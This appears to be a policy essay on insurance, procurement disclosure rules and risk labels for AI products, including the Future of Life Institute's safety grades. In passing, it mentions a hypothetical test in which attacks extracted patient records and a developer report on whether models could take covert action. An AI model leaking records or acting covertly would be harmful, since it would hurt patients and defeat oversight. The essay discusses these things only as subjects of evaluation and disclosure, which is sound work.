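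Frontier developers have found that they can't buy enough insurance. In its October share registration, Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. It calls the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to obtain some cover on reasonable terms or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

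The available figures support this warning, although companies have legal reasons to make such warnings as broad as possible. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic had agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, 30 times Munich Re's limit, and was using its own funds to help pay it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that cover in the billions doesn't exist.

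It would be useful to investors if companies disclosed the total limit of their insurance, the amount they must pay before cover begins, and the main exclusions. Investors can't tell from a general warning that cover may be inadequate whether a developer has $300 million of insurance or none.

### Insurers as private regulators

The safety incentives that Tomei and colleagues expect from insurers have good precedents. In 1894 US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and manufacturers later needed its mark, in practice, to sell many appliances. American malpractice insurers pooled data on claims against anaesthetists with the profession's society, and cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted the resulting safety practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, although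 the insurers were only one cause.

The incentive works when the insurer would pay for most of the harm. In the account agent example, requiring a person to approve large payments might cut the chance of a $500,000 error from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected loss would fall by $5,000, and it could offer most of that as a discount.

Premium discounts are a weak incentive for safety when the policy limit is far below the possible harm. Suppose a firm has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 billion disaster, and its policy pays at most $50 million. A safeguard that halved the chance would save the public $2.5 million a year on average but the insurer only $25,000. If the safeguard cost $1 million, no discount the insurer could afford would persuade the firm to buy it.

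Exclusions would weaken the incentive further. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream models for now, because those losses are the most likely to occur together. This would bring the price in the 1,000-firm example back towards $13,600, but it would leave insurers with little reason to examine the model developers. Insurers would also need detailed logs to enforce the exclusion, since a bad answer could come from the model or from the way the customer set it up.

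Competition can loosen standards too. When insurers have plenty of capital but too few customers, those that require expensive safeguards lose business to those that don't. Trout and colleagues argue that cyber insurers could have reduced the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021 by requiring basic controls, such as a second login check, earlier. AI insurers already compete on convenience. Testudo planned to sell its cover without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

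The evidence on whether cyber insurers reduce harm is mixed. A survey of German businesses found that losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made those firms more careful, but careful firms may also have been more likely to buy insurance. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers have reduced harm.

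Pricing can also discourage the reporting that insurers need. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover directors because of a safety problem reported internally under the September accord. That threat might make directors fix problems sooner, but it would also give staff a reason not to record them. Pooling reports confidentially, as in the anaesthesia project, would let insurers learn from near misses without using each one against the company that reported it.

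Given these objections, insurers can help reduce ordinary losses at firms that use AI but can do little to prevent catastrophes at the companies that build it. The compulsory cover that Trout proposes could do more to prevent catastrophes if it came from a mutual, an insurer owned by its members. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' failures and so have a reason to inspect those rivals, as US nuclear operators have inspected each other since the Three Mile Island accident. Six developers contributing $5 billion each would provide $30 billion. Trout and colleagues expect disasters costing the low tens of billions to strain private insurers and larger ones to need government money.

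## What buyers and other non-specialists can use

Before a hospital asks an insurer to cover an AI assistant, its purchasing team must decide whether AI suits the task, which product to buy, what staff should check, and what would make the hospital stop using it. Most people on such a team aren't AI specialists, and neither are the nurses and patients affected by its decisions.

### What suppliers must give federal agencies

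The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies, has two current memos on buying AI. The more recent, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out President Trump's order that the language models agencies buy be truthful and ideologically neutral.

Agencies must ask every language model vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way for users to report bad outputs. Depending on the planned use, an agency may also ask for test results on bias and accuracy, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and details of any changes the vendor made to another company's model.

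None of the four compulsory items has to include a particular figure, so an agency comparing two vendors could receive two cards with no test in common. Many vendors are resellers, and OMB accepts that what they can provide depends on the developer's cooperation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Departments are applying the memo differently. DOE (2026) made it mandatory policy across the Energy Department in May. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the Defense Department issued standard contract wording that gives suppliers 15 business days to respond to a complaint about an output, but its buyers may adjust the wording to the risk of each purchase. That flexibility makes sense for a single purchase but makes the resulting disclosures harder to compare.

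The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, added a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. Contractors must report security incidents that may affect that data within 72 hours and provide a summary of the steps an AI agent recorded while doing a task (MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*).

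Buyers may benefit more from the clause's requirement that contractors report, within seven days, a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards or degrades performance (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can also run its own automated tests and suspend the model at any time, but without notice of changes, an agency can't know that its test results are out of date.

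But a contractor can report only the changes it knows about. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a firm building on another company's model may depend on that company for the information, and remains responsible even though it doesn't control the model. The firm would need the developer to make a matching promise to report changes, which a small firm may struggle to get.

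### European clauses and a template for banks

The EU model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, give public buyers ready-made terms, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version commits the supplier to managing risks, documenting the system, allowing human oversight and meeting agreed levels of accuracy. The clauses are voluntary and leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract.

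Contract clauses have become more useful since the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because a city can use them now to obtain much of the information those duties would require. The city and its supplier still have to agree on the accuracy figure and how to measure it, so two cities could sign identical clauses and hold their suppliers to different standards.

*Advanced Technology Operationalisation Framework for Financial Institutions & Vendors* (Savinykh and Bucicoiu, 2025), a paper hosted by a trade-finance association, has a more detailed template for banks. Its example model card has fields for the model's version, purpose and restrictions, the data behind it, the results for different groups of cases, and known limitations. A questionnaire covers the product from selection to daily use, including how the supplier arrived at the final configuration, which tests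 it ran before launch, which of those will continue afterwards, and when it expects the next review.

The questions are open-ended, and the paper is not binding and presents its two writers' own views. Its main strength is separating the product from the installation. Savinykh and Bucicoiu use "system card" for a document about one customer's deployment, including local settings, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use it for one about a model at release. A bank that asked for a system card without defining the term could receive the wrong document.

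### Facts about the buyer's own setting

Suppose a supplier sells banks a tool that reads trade documents and flags possible fraud. In the supplier's test, 90% of the documents are typed and 10% are scans of handwritten forms. The tool misreads 1% of the typed documents and 10% of the handwritten ones, so its overall error rate is 1.9%. A bank whose customers send 60% of their documents as handwritten scans should expect an error rate of 6.4%. The 1.9% figure is accurate, but it would mislead that bank unless the supplier also published the two separate rates.

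A separate rate for each type of document solves the problem only if the supplier has tested the types the bank receives. Otherwise the bank has to run its own test. The other memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires agencies to test proposed systems before choosing one, as far as practicable. Contracts must also let them keep testing afterwards, for example every quarter. Agencies must use their own data in independent evaluations. That data should resemble the data in real use, and the vendor shouldn't be able to see it.

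The results of these tests may not reach other buyers, though. OMB forbids contract terms that would stop an agency from sharing a vendor's test results internally, but it doesn't require agencies to publish them. A hospital outside the government may therefore have to repeat tests that a federal health agency has already run.

The way staff use a system can matter as much as the data. Under federal policy, an AI use is "high-impact" and needs extra safeguards when its output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone, such as whether they get a job. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that résumé-screening software is generally not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*. The same software would probably be high-impact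 in an office where officials read only its summary. A developer's report can't establish how a particular office uses the software.

### Four ways to describe one assistant

Even when a hospital has run its own test, it has to explain the results to people who didn't take part. Suppose its assistant drafts replies to patients, and the hospital tested it on 2,000 past messages. A technical table might look like this:

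| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Version and date | 3.2, May 2026 |
| Drafts with any error | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%; interval 2.3% to 3.7%) |
| English drafts with an error | 42 of 1,800 (2.3%) |
| Spanish drafts with an error | 18 of 200 (9.0%) |
| Drafts with an error that could harm a patient | 4 of 2,000 (0.2%; interval 0.05% to 0.5%) |
| Attacks that extracted a patient's record | 16 of 200 (8.0%) |

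The hospital could present the same facts in three other ways:

| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Grade | B |
| Label | Use: drafting replies to patients. Errors: 30 in 1,000 drafts. Dangerous errors: 2 in 1,000. Needs: a nurse to read every draft. Tested: version 3.2, May 2026 |
| Short narrative | About 30 in every 1,000 drafts will contain an error, and about two will contain one that could hurt a patient. Spanish drafts go wrong nearly four times as often as English ones. If we send 50,000 replies a year, nurses should expect to catch about 100 dangerous drafts, though the true number could be anywhere from 27 to 256. |

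A safety officer would want the table because she can use it to recalculate the error rate for a clinic where most patients write in Spanish. A busy manager may miss the Spanish result among the other rows, and the table doesn't include guidance on what to do about it.

The grade is quick to read and makes it easy to rank 20 products. But it gives the nurse nothing to act on, and the manager can't tell whether the B reflects the errors, the leaks or an average of the two. The label gives the nurse an instruction and the manager two rates to compare with a competitor's, though this example omits the Spanish result and the attacks.

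The narrative connects the test to the hospital's own workload, which helps the board decide how many nurses it needs. It is also the easiest format to slant. A supplier could write a true paragraph that covers only the English drafts, and a reader comparing two suppliers' paragraphs might not notice that they cover different things. A label with fixed fields makes this harder.

### From 37 indicators to one letter

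The best-known grades for AI developers come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies. Anthropic got the top grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains up to 3 June, mostly from public documents. It also sent the companies a survey, which five of them completed. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

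| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- | C- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
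| Overall score | 37 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| Overall grade | | C+ | C | C | D+ | D- |

The institute's choice to weight the domains equally has a large effect on the scores. Existential safety, the weakest domain across the industry, covers plans for controlling future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. If the institute left it out, Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9, a B-. A government worried about catastrophe would want that domain included, while a hospital buying a scheduling assistant might not.

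A company with a better overall grade can do worse on the issues a buyer cares about. Meta ranks well above Z.ai overall, but Z.ai did better on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and past incidents. That domain also includes a company's military work, so it doesn't measure product safety alone.

The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain, because the institute wanted them to emphasise what they thought most critical. This is a reasonable use of expertise, but readers can't calculate how much any one indicator counted. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects seven similar opinions or wide disagreement.

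Small differences in score can change the letter grade. OpenAI's score of 2.28 fell just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five experts had graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its score would have risen by about 0.03, enough for a C+. A larger difference can also leave the grade unchanged. OpenAI scored 2.10 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and also got a C.

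The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its AI Safety Index can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would get a low grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* concludes that the index is better for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products, which seems right. A purchasing team could use it to decide which suppliers to question more closely, but not to choose between two assistants. Developers have also released major new models since June.

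### How people read numbers and words

For decades, psychologists have studied how people understand risk, mostly with medical and weather examples. Their results are relevant to what an AI label should contain.

Counts are often easier to reason with than percentages. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave people problems like the leak monitor whose alarms were mostly false. People reasoned correctly about 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts, such as "95 of 100 leaks". The same researchers later found a similar improvement among doctors, so professional training doesn't remove the difficulty. Even with counts, more than half the answers were wrong, which is a good reason for a label to state the final result ("about one alarm in 100 is real").

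Words such as "unlikely" convey probability less reliably without numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines its terms numerically: "unlikely" means a probability of at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what such terms meant in the panel's sentences. Readers' estimates tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended, but they matched the definitions better when the numbers appeared beside the words.

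AI developers seldom define the probability words they use. In its August risk report, Anthropic says its models are unlikely to be good at covert action. One reader might take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%, and both would fit the climate panel's definition. A developer that can't defend a precise probability could still publish the range it means by each word.

Companies may fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in five experiments with 5,780 people. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but numerical ranges reduced their trust in the figures only slightly. Vague verbal warnings reduced it more. The experiments used statistics on subjects such as unemployment, so they are only indirect evidence about products on sale, but they suggest that the hospital would lose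 little credibility by reporting "27 to 256".

Privacy policies are the nearest parallel to AI labels, since companies publish long documents that few customers read. Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010) tested several formats on 764 people and found that standardised ones, including a table modelled on nutrition labels, helped readers find information faster and more accurately. This supports using fixed fields in AI labels. But the participants were given questions to answer, whereas a purchasing manager has to know what to look for and may not act on the information after finding it.

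### Risk as a shared language

In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2023) proposed a disclosure format for purchasing teams and regulators. They argued that risk could be a "lingua franca" for engineers, managers and officials, because managers already weigh the chance of bad events and engineers can express risk as the expected value of a harm. They thought model cards were too technical for many readers and technical reports too loosely organised.

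Sherman and Eisenberg's risk profile sorts risks into nine categories, including misuse, privacy, security, bias, performance and long-term risk. A summary table shows which categories apply to a product and whether the developer has taken measures against each. Longer sections then describe specific risks, test results and compliance with laws and standards. Sherman and Eisenberg wrote profiles of five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, using only public information.

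A yes-or-no table treats every risk as equally likely and equally serious, so a remote danger gets the same mark as one that affects job applicants today. The table's designers identified this as its main weakness. Scores would fix it in principle, but without data on actual harm, the scores would depend on the opinions of whoever assigned them. The designers chose the yes-or-no table as the more cautious option.

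The table also does little to help buyers compare general-purpose chatbots. Almost any of them can leak data, give biased answers or help someone do harm, so most would have nearly the same marks. A tick under "privacy" doesn't show how often a chatbot leaks records.

Since 2023, categories of AI risk have come into wider use than a common language for describing those risks. The MIT study of 200 companies used a list of 24 risks, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies' practices in six domains. Federal buyers ask for documents rather than an account of each risk. More records of real incidents exist now than when Sherman and Eisenberg wrote, which slightly weakens their objection to scores. But few of those records include how much the system was used, which a score would need.

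### Layered disclosure

Tomei and colleagues have a strong case for giving up detail when the reader is not a specialist. A hospital manager won't read a system card of several hundred pages, so a simple figure may be her only alternative to the supplier's sales pitch. But a summary may leave out the details that matter.

In the example of the invented assistant, dropping details does harm because some hospitals have many Spanish-speaking patients, and the average hides a fact that could change their decision. One average would serve every hospital if they all had the same patients and staff. Simplification works when readers share a purpose and a setting, but AI products have unusually varied uses.

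Layered disclosure is meant to serve both specialists and non-specialists. The supplier publishes a short label for everyone, a page of explanation for managers and a technical table for specialists, and gives sensitive evidence to an auditor or regulator. The Future of Life Institute already does much of this, with a scorecard, a two-page summary and a full report that contains the evidence its experts saw. The weakness is in the most detailed layer, because nobody outside the institute can see the individual grades.

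Layered disclosures, which put a short summary in front of the full text, can also give a false sense that people have been informed. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009) tested privacy policy formats on 749 internet users, who answered questions faster but less accurately with layered policies than with ordinary ones. Many readers will never see what a supplier moves to a lower layer.

A sensible rule would therefore apply the test of materiality to each layer and put any fact that could reverse the reader's decision in the top one, even if it makes the product look worse. The hospital assistant's label would then need two more fields: the group for which the assistant performed worst (Spanish drafts, 90 errors in 1,000) and the share of attacks that succeeded (80 in 1,000). The supplier can't know which hospitals have Spanish-speaking patients, but a compulsory "worst result" field would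 alert the ones that do.

The layers must also agree. If the supplier updates the assistant to version 3.3 and retests only its English drafts, the label should keep the old Spanish figure with its date, or state that the new version has no Spanish result. An auditor could check this by tracing each number on the label back to the table and the test records behind it, without judging how safe the assistant is.
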